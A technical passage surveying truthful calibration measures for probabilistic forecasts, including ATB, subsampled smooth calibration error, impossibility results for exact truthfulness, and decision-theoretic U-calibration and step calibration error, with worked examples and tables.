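Hartline and colleagues call any score of the second kind an unnormalised binned squared error. Every such score is truthful, regardless of how many bins it uses or how it forms them, as long as the bins don't depend on the outcomes. This excludes interval calibration error, which uses whichever bins give the lowest score once the outcomes are known.

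Truthfulness alone does not make these scores useful. With a single bin, the score is the squared difference between the average report and the average outcome, so it misses miscalibration when reports that are too high offset reports that are too low.

A small change fixes ordinary squared binned ECE. The evaluator sorts the reports, breaks ties at random, and cuts the sorted list into k bins of equal size. The score then divides by the same bin size for every bin, and the forecaster can't change that size. With two such bins in the example above, the truthful forecaster's expected error is 0.0040. Random tie-breaking splits the constant forecaster's reports into two bins of 50 instead of one bin of 100, and its expected error is 0.0041.

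This quantile-binned error is sound only if the number of bins grows with the number of questions, since a fixed number of wide bins can hide miscalibration however many questions there are. The number of forecasts in each bin must also grow, or chance error will not vanish. Hartline and colleagues suggest about T^(1/3) bins for T questions, which is ten bins for 1,000 questions.

Another way to deal with chance error is to use a score in which it averages to zero. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the forecasts by report, multiply each error by the next one in the list, and average the products. If the events are independent, a calibrated forecaster's expected score is zero. They prove that the expected score is never negative when the questions are random draws and each report depends only on its own question, so under those conditions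 a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by misreporting.

However, a forecaster who sees the whole batch can get an expected score below zero by misreporting. If 50 events have a probability of 0.6 and 50 have a probability of 0.8, it can report numbers very close to 0.7, spaced so that the two kinds of event alternate in the sorted list. Neighbouring errors then have opposite signs on average, and the expected score is about −0.01. This does not work against ATB, because its proof covers forecasters who choose all their reports together.

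### Comparison with the older measures

Averaging over all the cuts lets ATB detect miscalibration in a narrow range of reports, even though each cut makes only two bins. The reason also links ATB to smooth calibration error. Suppose the weighting function in the smooth error never falls as the reports increase. It is then an average of step functions, each −1 below some cut and +1 above it, and the constants −1 and +1. Since the weighting function's slope can't exceed 1, no small range of cuts can dominate this average. Under a step function, the weighted error is the difference between the two bins' sums. Under a constant, it is the total of all the errors or its negative, and its size can't exceed the combined size of the two bins' sums at any cut. Functions that also fall need a longer argument based on the same idea.

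Hartline and colleagues use this to prove, for any record,

(2/9) · smCE² ≤ ATB ≤ 6 · smCE

(1/18) · distance² ≤ ATB ≤ 3 · distance

The distance here is the lower distance from calibration, the version that depends only on reports and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues showed that it is within a constant factor of the smooth error. Both measures are complete and sound in the strict sense, so ATB is too.

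The gap between the two sides of each bound reflects real differences between records. For the forecaster who says 0.5 on ten days that all turn out wet, the smooth error is 0.5 per forecast and ATB is its square, 0.25. For the one who says 0.49 on five dry days and 0.51 on five wet ones, the smooth error is 0.0049 and ATB is 0.0024, about half of it rather than its square. The second record's ECE is 0.49, but it would be 0 if every report were 0.5. ATB avoids such jumps, because changing the reports by ε on average changes it by at most 6ε.

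One variant adds the sizes of the two sums instead of their squares, then divides by T. It is not truthful, but it stays within a constant factor of the smooth error. On the four rain forecasts above, it gives 0.310, while the smooth error is 0.305.

ATB is also quick to compute. A program sorts the reports and then makes one pass in each direction, which takes order T log T steps in total. An approximation good enough for testing calibration takes order T steps. The algorithm for smooth calibration error in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) takes order T log² T steps and is considerably more complicated. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that exactly computing the original distance, which also depends on the features of each case, is NP-hard in general, though an efficient method exists for a plain list of reports and outcomes.

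The proof of truthfulness also gives a simple test of calibration. A calibrated forecaster's expected ATB is at most 1/(4T), so its score exceeds 1/T at most a quarter of the time. Hartline and colleagues show that a forecaster whose distance from calibration is above a certain multiple of 1/√T scores more than 2/T at least three quarters of the time. No test can reliably detect a much smaller distance from the same number of forecasts.

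### How much does ATB reward information?

Truthful reports and always reporting the average no longer tie when the forecaster doesn't know what mixture of questions it will face. Suppose each question is drawn at random and is equally likely to have a 0.6 or a 0.8 chance of being answered correctly. A forecaster who always says 0.7 is calibrated over the long run, but the average chance in any one batch will differ a little from 0.7. Hartline and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is then the only way to minimise expected ATB.

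They also prove that a calibrated forecaster's expected ATB is exactly its expected Brier score divided by T. On 100 questions this gives 0.20/100 = 0.0020 for the truthful forecaster and 0.21/100 = 0.0021 for the constant. The table adds two miscalibrated forecasters:

| Reports | Expected ATB, 100 questions | Expected ATB, 10,000 questions | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 (truthful) | 0.0020 | 0.000020 | 0.200 |
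| 0.7 throughout | 0.0021 | 0.000021 | 0.210 |
| 0.72 throughout | 0.0025 | 0.00042 | 0.210 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.263 |

ATB puts all four in a sensible order. In the earlier example of 100 questions, ECE preferred the constant 0.72 to the truth.

But honesty's advantage in ATB over always forecasting 0.7 is tiny and shrinks like 1/T, while the difference in Brier score stays at 0.01. On a single test of 100 questions, the ATB difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.001, ten times its mean. A longer test does not help, because the mean and the standard deviation both shrink like 1/T. For the Brier score, the difference of 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.009 on 100 questions and 0.0009 on 10,000, so a long test reliably identifies the better-informed forecaster.

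A very small miscalibration outweighs the entire advantage that informative forecasts have under ATB. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of question apart but says 0.62 and 0.82, each two percentage points too high, expects an ATB of about 0.0024 on 100 questions. That is worse than the ATB of a forecaster who always says 0.7, although the Brier score, 0.2004, is much better. A developer who picks systems by ATB alone could therefore still choose the one that always reports its overall accuracy. Multiplying ATB by T would keep the advantage of informative forecasts from shrinking, but it would increase the noise by the same factor, and calibrated forecasters' errors would no longer vanish on long tests.

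### Outcomes that depend on each other

The guarantee fails when outcomes are correlated, because the variance of their sum is then no longer the sum of their variances. Suppose it always rains in both of two neighbouring towns or in neither, each with probability 1/2. A forecaster who honestly says 50% for both towns gets an ATB of 0.25 whether or not it rains. Saying 25% for one town and 75% for the other lowers the score to 0.203 in both cases, as the first two rows of the table of outcomes show. Test questions that share a source or a topic may have the same problem.

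Independence also resolves an apparent paradox, which Hartline and colleagues suggest may be why nobody had found such a measure earlier. A truthful error should fall as the reports move closer to what happens, but ATB can rise. If days alternate between dry and wet, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who predicts every day perfectly both have an ATB of zero. A forecaster halfway between them, who says 25% on dry days and 75% on wet days, is badly calibrated and has an ATB of 0.016.

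The 25% and 75% reports are not halfway between the other two forecasts of the whole batch. A true halfway forecast would give a 50% chance that the days are certain to alternate and a 50% chance that they behave like independent coin tosses. The days are correlated under that belief, so no list of separate probabilities can express it.

### More than two possible outcomes

Lu and colleagues extended the method to forecasts with many possible outcomes, such as an image classifier's probabilities for 100 kinds of object. To calculate their classwise error, they treat each class as a separate yes-or-no forecast, compute its unnormalised binned squared error, and average the errors over the classes. The original proof applies to each class separately.

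Many evaluations use only the classifier's top answer and its probability. A truthful binary score is not truthful when applied to these confidences, because the forecaster also chooses which answer is graded. Suppose there are ten classes, and every question has a 50% chance of class A, 40% of class B and 10% of class C. An honest forecaster picks A with 50% confidence, and its expected error on 100 questions is 0.25/100 = 0.0025. A strategic forecaster reports 10% for all ten classes. If the tie-breaking rule selects C, its confidence is also exactly right, but its expected error is only 0.09/100 = 0.0009, because an answer that is wrong 90% of the time is more predictable than one that is right half the time.

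Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a term to the calibration error: the share of wrong answers divided by the number of questions, n. If the chosen answer has probability q of being right and the reported confidence is accurate, each question now adds [q(1 − q) + (1 − q)]/n² = (1 − q²)/n² to the expected error. This amount falls as q rises, so the forecaster does best by choosing the most likely answer. The honest forecaster's expected error becomes 0.0075, and the strategic forecaster's becomes 0.0099. The added term is at most 1/n, so the score still measures calibration on a long test.

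They also prove that when two forecasters are both calibrated, a truthful batch measure never gives the better-informed one a higher expected error. "Better-informed" means more refined in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense. The proof treats the better-informed forecaster's predictions as the true chances and the other forecaster's predictions as a misreport of them.

### Rankings of models and the number of bins

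*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the number of bins affects model rankings because ECE has a bias that depends on a model's accuracy and grows with the number of bins. The correctness of a more accurate model's answers varies less by chance, so with many bins its ECE is lower even if its calibration is no better.

In their comparison of ordinary and truthful errors, Lu and colleagues tested image classifiers on 5,000 images from a standard set with 100 classes. They saved many versions of each model during training and corrected each version with temperature scaling. The table gives the rank correlation between each calibration error and the share of images the model got wrong. A value of 1 means the two rankings match, and a negative value means more accurate versions tended to look worse calibrated.

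| Error, for versions of one architecture | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binned ECE of the confidence | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Squared error of the confidence, equal-sized bins | 0.97 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| The same with the truthful correction | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Truthful classwise error | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The truthful errors never reverse the ranking, and the classwise error hardly changes between 20 bins and 5. When Lu and colleagues compared nine architectures, even the ordinary error's correlation stayed positive, though it fell from 0.97 to 0.60. The classwise error's correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.87.

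These results are weaker evidence for the confidence score than they appear. The second and third rows differ only by the correction, which is the share of wrong answers divided by n. Adding a model's error rate to a score naturally brings the score closer to that rate.

The number of bins still matters for the truthful confidence error because it changes how heavily real miscalibration counts. Suppose every answer has a 70% chance of being right and every confidence is two percentage points too high. Before the division by n², chance error and the correction together contribute about 2,550, regardless of the number of bins. The miscalibration contributes 2,000 with five bins of 1,000 images but only 5 with 2,000 bins, so with that many bins the score barely measures calibration.

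The classwise error agrees with accuracy for a related reason. Its expected value for a calibrated model is the multi-class Brier score divided by the number of classes and by n, and the corrected models were close to calibrated. The stable rankings therefore show that truthful errors order such models by the quality of their predictions, as the theory predicts, but not that these errors can identify the best-calibrated model. Lu and colleagues also warn that their ranking guarantee may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, since the confidences these models state can be far from calibrated.

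## Limits of truthful scoring when forecasts are made in sequence

ATB's guarantee depends on the forecaster fixing all its reports before it sees any outcome. When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can lower even ATB by choosing later reports to cancel earlier errors. Researchers have designed sequential measures that come close to being truthful, but no sequential measure that is complete and sound can be exactly truthful.

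### Scoring random subsets of the forecasts

Haghtalab and colleagues proposed the subsampled smooth calibration error, or SSCE. Once the record is complete, the evaluator tosses a fair coin for each forecast to decide whether to keep it, then computes the smooth calibration error of the forecasts that remain. SSCE is the average of this error over all possible outcomes of the tosses. An evaluator could estimate it from a few hundred random subsets. The errors here are totals over the sequence.

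A later error can offset an earlier one only if both are counted. Under SSCE, a random subset contains both errors of a pair a quarter of the time, neither a quarter of the time, and exactly one of them half the time. The forecaster cannot control which errors are counted together.

In the earlier example with blocks of three outcomes (a coin, a certain 0 and a certain 1), scoring a random subset removes the whole benefit of misreporting. The honest forecaster has one error of 1/2 in each block, and the subset includes it half the time. The strategic forecaster has two errors of 1/2 with opposite signs, and the subset includes exactly one of them half the time. The net error in the subset therefore has the same distribution for both forecasters, so their SSCE is the same.

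Other strategies still gain something. If all the coin flips come first, the forecaster can wait and offset only the net surplus. Nudging the forecasts of fair coins also helps a little:

| Sequence and strategy | Smooth error, honest | Smooth error, strategic | SSCE, honest | SSCE, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blocks of three, offsetting in every block | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 coins, then certain outcomes, offsetting the surplus | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
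| 10,000 fair coins, nudging | 40 | 5 to 13 | 28 | 20 to 23 |

On fair coins, half of the variance in the honest forecaster's sampled error comes from the coins and half from the random choice of subset. A strategy can remove only the half that comes from the coins. Halving the variance divides the typical error by √2, so on a long run of fair coins no strategy can lower the typical error by much more than a factor of about 1.4.

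### Why honesty is close to optimal

For independent events, the proof compares both forecasters' calibration errors with σ, the standard deviation of the total number of events that occur. If event t has probability pₜ, then σ² is the sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ) over all events.

The honest forecaster's error is at most of order σ, apart from a small term that a more careful proof removes. This bound would follow immediately if the smooth error used only constant weights, because the number of events differs from its expected value by at most σ on average. Haghtalab and colleagues show that allowing all gradually changing weights raises the error by only a constant factor.

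No strategy can get far below σ either. Whatever number the forecaster reports, at least one of the two outcomes differs from it by 1/2 or more. That outcome has a probability of at least pₜ(1 − pₜ), so the expected number of these large misses is at least σ². If a finished record has N large misses, the sum of the errors over a random subset has a variance of at least N/16, even if the errors cancel in the full record. The sampled error is therefore typically of order √N, which is of order σ.

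Dependent outcomes are harder to handle because σ becomes random. For example, the outcomes might be coin flips until heads are far ahead and fully predictable after that, so the remaining uncertainty depends on the errors so far. Haghtalab and colleagues divide the sequence into stretches, each with about twice the variance of the one before, and bound the error in each stretch separately.

The paper proves that honest forecasting has an expected SSCE of at most c times the lowest possible, where c is the same for every sequence, but it doesn't give a value for c. Multiplying the constants in the proof gives more than 100,000, while the strategies in the table reduce the expected SSCE by a factor of only about 1.4. Even that reduction could decide a contest between forecasters whose errors are mostly due to chance.

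SSCE is complete and sound in the looser sense. A forecaster who always says 72% for independent events with a 70% chance has an expected SSCE of at least 100 after 10,000 forecasts, compared with about 26 for an honest forecaster. Over T forecasts against an adversary, a forecaster with no knowledge can keep its SSCE to order √T, because SSCE is at most half the smooth error plus a constant times √T.

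### Why no sequential measure is exactly truthful

Haghtalab and colleagues left open whether a complete and sound measure could be exactly truthful. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) uses subsampling in a measure designed for people who act on forecasts, but this measure too is truthful only up to a constant factor when outcomes are independent. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful, even when all the outcomes are independent.

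The paper's introductory example is a series of fair coin flips followed by an equal number of events that are certain to happen. Suppose there are ten of each and all ten coins land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. An honest forecaster will have given heads a 50% chance ten times without heads ever coming up. It then correctly forecasts 100% for each of the ten certain events, but its final record still looks badly miscalibrated at 50%.

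A strategic forecaster reports honestly unless all ten coins land tails, in which case it keeps saying 50% for the events that are certain to happen. Its record is then perfectly calibrated, because it has said 50% twenty times and exactly ten of the events have happened. If the measure assigns this record a lower error than the honest forecaster's, the strategic forecaster has a lower expected error overall, because the two have the same error in every other case.

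This example does not yet prove the theorem, because a measure might consider the order of the forecasts and penalise the switch from coins to certain events. Completeness and soundness also restrict only the average error over many random records, so they do not strictly require one particular record to have a lower error than another.

### The hybrid argument

The full proof avoids both problems by comparing two ways of producing a random record. In both, the event happens half the time, independently:

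- The calibrated forecaster says 50% every time.
- The miscalibrated forecaster says 100% whenever the event is about to happen and 50% whenever it is not, so the event never follows its reports of 50%.

A complete and sound measure must give the second forecaster a higher expected error once the records are long enough. Gokul and colleagues then consider hybrid records, in which the first j forecasts follow the miscalibrated pattern and the rest follow the calibrated one. For records of four forecasts, the expected smooth calibration errors, as totals, are:

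| Forecasts that follow the miscalibrated pattern | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected smooth calibration error | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Since the error is higher at the right end of the table than at the left, it must rise somewhere in between. The largest rise here is at the last step. The same reasoning applies to any measure that gives the two ends different values, whether or not it depends on the order of the forecasts.

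Neighbouring hybrids differ in only one forecast, and only if the event happens on that occasion, in which case the forecast is 50% in one and 100% in the other. Because the error rises at this step, reporting 50% just before an event that is certain to happen gives a lower error than reporting 100%, on average over the possible histories of earlier forecasts and outcomes. It must therefore give a lower error for at least one of those histories.

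The last step turns that history into a forecasting problem, with a fair coin wherever the history contains a report of 50% and a certain event wherever it contains a report of 100%. One more certain event follows, and then fair coins until the end. An honest forecaster reproduces the history exactly if the early coins all land tails. Only in that case, the strategic forecaster reports 50% instead of 100% on the extra certain event, which lowers its expected error. Otherwise it reports honestly and has the same expected error as the honest forecaster.

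For four forecasts and the smooth calibration error, one such sequence is a fair coin flip followed by three certain events. If the coin lands tails, an honest forecaster finishes with an error of 1/2, while one who reports 50% for the last event finishes with an error of zero. The coin lands tails half the time, so misreporting in that case lowers the expected error by 1/4.

The theorem does not apply to the Brier score because, of the two original forecasters, the Brier score ranks the miscalibrated one higher. The calibrated forecaster averages 0.25 and the miscalibrated one 0.125 (lower is better), since the miscalibrated forecaster's reports reveal which events will happen. A measure of calibration has to penalise the miscalibrated forecaster, and this requirement creates the incentive to misreport.

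### The looser definitions do not help

The hybrid argument uses the strict definitions of complete and sound, but Gokul and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for the looser definitions. This version assumes the measure is truthful for dependent as well as independent outcomes.

Consider a single forecast of an event that has a 75% chance of happening. Under a truthful measure, someone who believes the chance is 50% expects no more error from saying 50% than from saying 75%. Raising the chance from 50% to 75% multiplies the probability that the event happens by 1.5 and halves the probability that it doesn't. The expected error of saying 50% therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.5, and the expected error of saying 75% falls by at most half. So when the true chance is 75%, the expected error of saying 50% is at most three times that of saying 75%.

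Repeating this argument over T forecasts would give a factor of 3^T, which is too large to be useful. Gokul and colleagues show by induction that the factor stays at 3 however long the sequence is. Under a truthful measure, the first forecast contributes to the error as it would under a proper scoring rule, and the rest of the error is a truthful measure of the other T − 1 forecasts.

If each event has a 75% chance of happening, soundness requires the error from always forecasting 50% to grow in proportion to T, the number of forecasts. The honest forecaster's error must then also grow in proportion to T, which completeness forbids. Under the Brier score, both errors grow this way, averaging 0.25 per forecast for the 50% forecaster and 0.1875 for the honest one.

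Pahan Dewasurendra independently obtained related impossibility results in two manuscripts from 2026. According to Gokul and colleagues, these also require truthfulness for dependent outcomes and use definitions of complete and sound close to the looser ones.

### How much a forecaster must be able to gain

The theorem guarantees only a tiny gain, because the forecaster has to wait for a rare history. Let Δ be the difference between the expected errors of the miscalibrated and calibrated forecasters in the hybrid argument. On some sequence of T independent outcomes, misreporting must lower the expected error by at least

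2^(2−T) · Δ/T

The power of 2 comes from the probability that all the early coins land tails, and the division by T from the number of steps over which Δ may be spread. When errors are measured as averages per forecast, Δ is at most 1, so the guaranteed gain for 100 forecasts is less than 10⁻³¹.

Rarer events can give a larger bound in long sequences. Replacing the coins with events of probability q changes the factor in front of Δ to (1 − q)^(T−1)/(qT), because the forecaster now waits for a run in which none of the unlikely events happen. For q = 1% and T = 100 forecasts, that factor is 0.37. But Δ may then be very small or even zero, because about one event in 100 forecasts is little evidence for telling the two forecasters apart.

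Gokul and colleagues show, by choosing q suitably, that the largest possible gain can't shrink as fast as 0.9^T, 0.99^T or any other fixed exponential rate. This lower bound holds for every complete and sound measure. Existing measures often allow much larger gains, such as the gaps of order √T for the smooth error.

### Subtracting an allowance for chance error

Gokul and colleagues also construct a measure that comes very close to this limit. With errors as averages per forecast, it is

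score = max(smCE − τ, 0) + λ × average Brier score

where τ is an allowance for chance error and λ is a small weight. Both can be set to T^(−α), with α between 0 and 1/2, so they vanish as the record grows. The measure is therefore still complete and sound.

The first term alone is nearly truthful. An honest forecaster's smooth error per forecast is at most of order 1/√T, which is well below τ in a long record, so its first term is almost always zero. A strategic forecaster can't get below zero, so for large T it can gain at most exp(−T^(1−2α)/32)/4. With a small α, this bound shrinks almost exponentially, nearly as fast as the impossibility theorem permits.

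However, a tiny absolute difference can still be a large ratio. If a strategic forecaster's expected error were zero and an honest forecaster's were even slightly positive, the ratio between them would be infinite. The Brier term prevents this because it adds at least λ times the average variance of the outcomes to every forecaster's expected error. Gokul and colleagues prove that the honest forecaster's expected excess over τ is at most a tiny multiple of the same variance. Honest reporting is therefore within a factor of 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) of optimal for large T, even when the outcomes depend on each other.

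Subtracting the allowance first is essential, because adding the Brier score to the full smooth error does not deter a forecaster from nudging its forecasts of fair coins. Once the allowance removes the smooth errors of both the honest and the nudging forecaster, the nudges bring no benefit and only worsen the Brier score. For the same reason, a calibrated forecaster who reports its separate beliefs of 60% and 80% now does better than one who always says 70%.

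### What the allowance hides

The price is that the first term ignores real miscalibration smaller than τ. The table uses α = 1/4, and its last column comes from the explicit constants in the proof:

| Forecasts | Allowance τ | Honest smooth error on fair coins | Honest score is at most this many times the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.0013 | 1.00003 |
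| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.0004 | 1 + 10⁻²² |

After 10,000 forecasts, a forecaster who says 59% for events with a 50% chance has a smooth error of about 0.09, more than twenty times that of an honest forecaster, but the first term of the score is still zero. The Brier term rises by about 3%, as it would for a calibrated forecaster who was slightly less well informed. So the score can't be used to tell that the forecasts are miscalibrated. Reducing the allowance to one percentage point would take 100 million forecasts.

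Some of the errors the allowance hides would be undetectable anyway, since Hartline and colleagues proved a detection limit of order 1/√T, or roughly 0.01 for 10,000 forecasts. But the allowance is ten times that, so it can hide an error of nine percentage points, which plain smooth error would easily reveal.

A larger α makes the allowance shrink faster, so the score detects smaller errors, but it also weakens the guarantee of truthfulness. The proof's constants are also conservative. On 10,000 fair coins, an allowance of 0.10 is twenty standard deviations of the honest forecaster's chance error. An allowance of 0.02 would still be four standard deviations, and no strategy could then lower the first term by more than about 10⁻⁷. The explicit bound does not cover such a small allowance, so an evaluator who wanted one would have to check by simulation that forecasters could not gain more from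 misreporting on other sequences.

The same construction works for other calibration measures, but the known allowances are larger. With the corresponding exponent of 1/4, the allowance for distance from calibration is 0.6 after 10,000 forecasts. The allowance for interval calibration error stays above 1, the largest possible error, until about 85 million forecasts.

### Does the impossibility matter in practice?

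The gain that the theorem guarantees is far too small to influence any real forecaster. Still, the theorem shows that designers have to accept some departure from exact truthfulness, and the two constructions do this differently. SSCE remains sensitive to small miscalibration but lets a forecaster remove a noticeable part of its chance error by misreporting. The score with an allowance leaves a forecaster almost nothing to gain by misreporting, but it is insensitive to moderate miscalibration unless the record is very long.

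In a contest between well-calibrated forecasters, the first term of the score with an allowance would usually be zero for everyone, so the Brier term would decide the winner. Organisers could get nearly the same ranking from the Brier score alone, which is exactly truthful, and would lose only the extra penalty for large calibration errors. The case for the score with an allowance is stronger when the evaluator needs a single number that approaches zero for every calibrated forecaster, which the Brier score does not provide.

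All of these guarantees, including the Brier score's, assume that the forecasts do not affect the outcomes. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which the first outcome is a fair coin toss. If the forecaster says 0% before the first toss, every later outcome is 0. Otherwise, every later outcome is also a fair coin toss. Honest reports of 50% lead to a total Brier loss of 2,500 over 10,000 forecasts and an SSCE of about 28. A forecaster who says 0% throughout expects a Brier loss of 1/2 and an SSCE of 1/4. Haghtalab and colleagues call this example highly contrived and suggest looking for a reasonable way to rule it out by limiting how outcomes may respond to forecasts.

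## Calibration scores designed to protect decision makers

An evaluator may care mostly about how much forecast errors harm people who act on the forecasts. Some measures therefore bound the regret of anyone who follows the forecasts, again measured against the best single report in hindsight. Errors are totals over the sequence unless marked as per forecast.

### One score for every user

Suppose a person's loss is 1 from getting soaked and α from carrying an umbrella, where α is between 0 and 1. Someone who trusts the forecast carries the umbrella when the reported chance of rain is above α. This person's loss is a proper scoring rule for the forecaster, because if the true chance is p, no report leads to a better decision than p. The same holds for any user who takes the best action for the reported probability.

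A good score under one proper rule does not protect users with other stakes. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. Over 100 days, half of them wet, its Brier loss is 20, compared with 25 for always saying 50%. But suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 0.1 and getting soaked is a loss of 1. A person who follows the forecasts then loses 15 in total, 5 from carrying the umbrella and 10 from getting soaked, while a person who carries it every day loses only 10. Every other bounded proper rule has the same weakness.

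The U-calibration error of Kleinberg and colleagues is the worst regret over all proper scoring rules S with values between −1 and 1:

U-calibration error = the largest value, over S, of Σₜ S(rₜ, yₜ) − minᵥ Σₜ S(v, yₜ)

If this is small, no user with stakes of that size would have done much better by ignoring the forecasts and acting the same way every day.

V-calibration error is a simpler version that considers only umbrella decisions. Let N₋ be the number of days with a report below α and X₋ the number of those days that were wet, and define N₊ and X₊ in the same way for reports above α. A person who follows the forecasts leaves the umbrella at home on the N₋ days. Always carrying it would have saved X₋ − αN₋, and never carrying it would have saved αN₊ − X₊. Then

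V-calibration error = 2 × the largest value, over α, of max(X₋ − αN₋, αN₊ − X₊)

Any bounded proper scoring rule gives the same regret as a mixture of umbrella decisions with different values of α. The U-calibration error is therefore at least the V-calibration error and at most twice as large. The factor of 2 comes from the scale of the losses.

Calibrated forecasts protect every user in this sense, since the U-calibration error is at most four times the ECE. Uncalibrated forecasts can also protect users. For example, if it rains throughout the first half of a sequence and never in the second, a forecaster who always reports the frequency of rain so far has almost no U-calibration error, even though its ECE is about 0.35T.

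### Why the worst case over proper rules is not truthful

Honest reports minimise expected regret for any one user picked in advance, because they minimise that user's expected loss and the benchmark depends only on the outcomes, which the forecaster can't influence. But U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user, and which user that is depends on the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster honestly says 50% on 100 days. If 54 are wet, the worst-off user is someone whose α is just above 0.5 and who never carried an umbrella. If only 46 are wet, it is someone whose α is just below 0.5 and who always carried one. Misreporting can reduce the expected regret of whichever user turns out worst off, even though it can't reduce the expected regret of any particular user.

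Qiao and Zhao describe three ways to do this. The table gives approximate expected V-calibration errors for sequences of 200 days, with and without scoring random subsets of the forecasts.

| Misreporting strategy | Honest | Strategic | Honest, subsampled | Strategic, subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching up: 5/8 on 100 coins, then on some certain 1s | 4 | almost 0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Avoiding a threshold: 50% throughout | 106 | 11 | 54 | 8 |
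| Hedging: 40% and 60% instead of 20% and 80% | 5.4 | almost 0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

### Patching up earlier errors

The first row is the earlier example from Haghtalab and colleagues. The strategic forecaster predicts 5/8 for 100 fair coin flips, then for some of the next 100 outcomes, which are certain to be 1. Without subsampling, its error is almost zero, compared with 4 for the honest forecaster.

Subsampling does not make V-calibration error truthful even on this sequence, although Qiao and Zhao say that it closes this gap because the random choice of days brings back an error of order √T. It removes most of the benefit of patching up, as the table shows, but the remaining advantage comes from hedging. Without patching anything up, the forecaster can say 5/8 on the coins and then honestly say 100% on every certain 1. People with α below 5/8 then carry an umbrella every day, which is also their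 best fixed choice. People with α above 5/8 leave it at home on the coin days, and would regret that only if more than 62 of the 100 coins came up 1. The expected V-calibration error is about 0.02, or 0.1 with subsampling.

### Exploiting the jump at a user's threshold

A tiny change in a forecast can change a user's decision. Suppose a forecaster says 49.9% on 50 wet days and 50.1% on 50 dry days. Someone with α = 0.5 gets soaked on every wet day and carries an umbrella on every dry day, at a total cost of 75. Either always or never carrying it would have cost 50. The V-calibration error is 50, but it would be zero if every report were exactly 50%.

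An honest forecaster can end up with a record like this if the true chances depend on earlier outcomes. Let the chance of rain start at 50%, rise a little after each wet day and fall a little after each dry one, with each step half the size of the one before. Four days might go like this:

| Day | True chance of rain | Outcome | Next chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | wet | 50.1% |
| 2 | 50.1% | dry | 50.05% |
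| 3 | 50.05% | dry | 50.025% |
| 4 | 50.025% | wet | 50.0375% |

Both wet days had a chance below 50.0375%, and both dry days had a chance above it. The same separation occurs for any outcomes and any number of days, because the later steps are too small to undo an earlier one. The chances follow a binary search for a threshold that separates the wet days from the dry ones. If the forecaster is honest, someone whose α equals the final value makes the wrong decision every day.

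The honest forecaster's U-calibration error therefore grows in proportion to T. A forecaster that says 50% every day misstates the chance by less than 0.2 percentage points, and its error is only of order √T. Subsampling does not help, because the same threshold separates the wet and dry days in every subset.

### Hedging by exaggerating uncertainty

In the hedging example, the chance of rain is 20% on each of 100 days and 80% on each of another 100, independently across days. An honest forecaster can be miscalibrated by chance at both values. If it rains on 24 of the 100 days with a 20% chance, someone with α just above 0.2 would have done better to carry an umbrella every day.

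A strategic forecaster says 40% and 60% instead. The person with α just above 0.2 then carries an umbrella every day and has no regret. People with α between 0.4 and 0.6 carry one only on the 60% days, and their regret would be positive only after an extremely unlikely run of weather. The strategic forecaster's expected U-calibration error shrinks exponentially with T, while the honest forecaster's grows like √T.

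Hedging makes some people worse off. Someone with α = 0.3 who follows honest forecasts expects to lose 20 from getting soaked 20 times and 30 from carrying the umbrella, a total of 50. With the hedged forecasts, this person carries the umbrella every day and loses 60. The best fixed choice also loses 60, so the person's regret rises from −10 to 0. This increase does not affect U-calibration, which measures only the largest regret over all users and is never negative. The harm does show up in the Brier score, because hedging raises the total Brier loss from 32 to 40.

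Subsampling does not prevent hedging because the margins that protect the hedger grow in proportion to T, while the random errors grow only in proportion to √T. For the same reason, a forecaster can have zero U-calibration error and still be badly miscalibrated. Qiao and Zhao give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 0% chance of rain before dry days and a 75% chance before days that are certain to be wet.

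### The conflict with truthfulness

Qiao and Zhao call a measure decision-theoretic if it is always at least a fixed fraction of the U-calibration error. They prove that no complete measure of this kind can be truthful in general, even approximately.

The proof uses the binary search with steps so small that the outcomes are practically indistinguishable from fair coin flips. If a forecaster always says 50% on fair coin flips, completeness requires its error to grow more slowly than T, so its error on the binary search must be similarly small. The honest forecaster's U-calibration error on the binary search grows in proportion to T, so its error under the new measure must too.

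This conflict is more serious than the impossibility result of Gokul and colleagues because the gain from misreporting can be proportional to T, while their result guarantees only a tiny gain. However, the new result applies only to measures that protect all decision makers, and its proof relies on outcomes that depend on each other. The subsampled smooth calibration error avoids the conflict because it doesn't protect every decision maker. It hardly distinguishes 50.1% from 50.05%, so it can be small even when a decision maker whose threshold lies between them always chooses wrongly.

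### Step calibration error

Qiao and Zhao propose the step calibration error, which adds up the errors of all reports at or below a cut-off:

step calibration error = the largest value, over α, of |Σ (yₜ − rₜ) over reports rₜ ≤ α|

For days with reports below a threshold, V-calibration compares the wet days with the threshold, so a hedging forecaster can be somewhat wrong without penalty. Step calibration compares the wet days with the reports and counts errors in both directions. In the hedging example, the days with 40% reports include about 20 fewer wet days than forecast, so the hedger's step error is about 20, while the honest forecaster's is about 5. The step error is always at least one eighth of the U-calibration error, so a low step error still protects every user.

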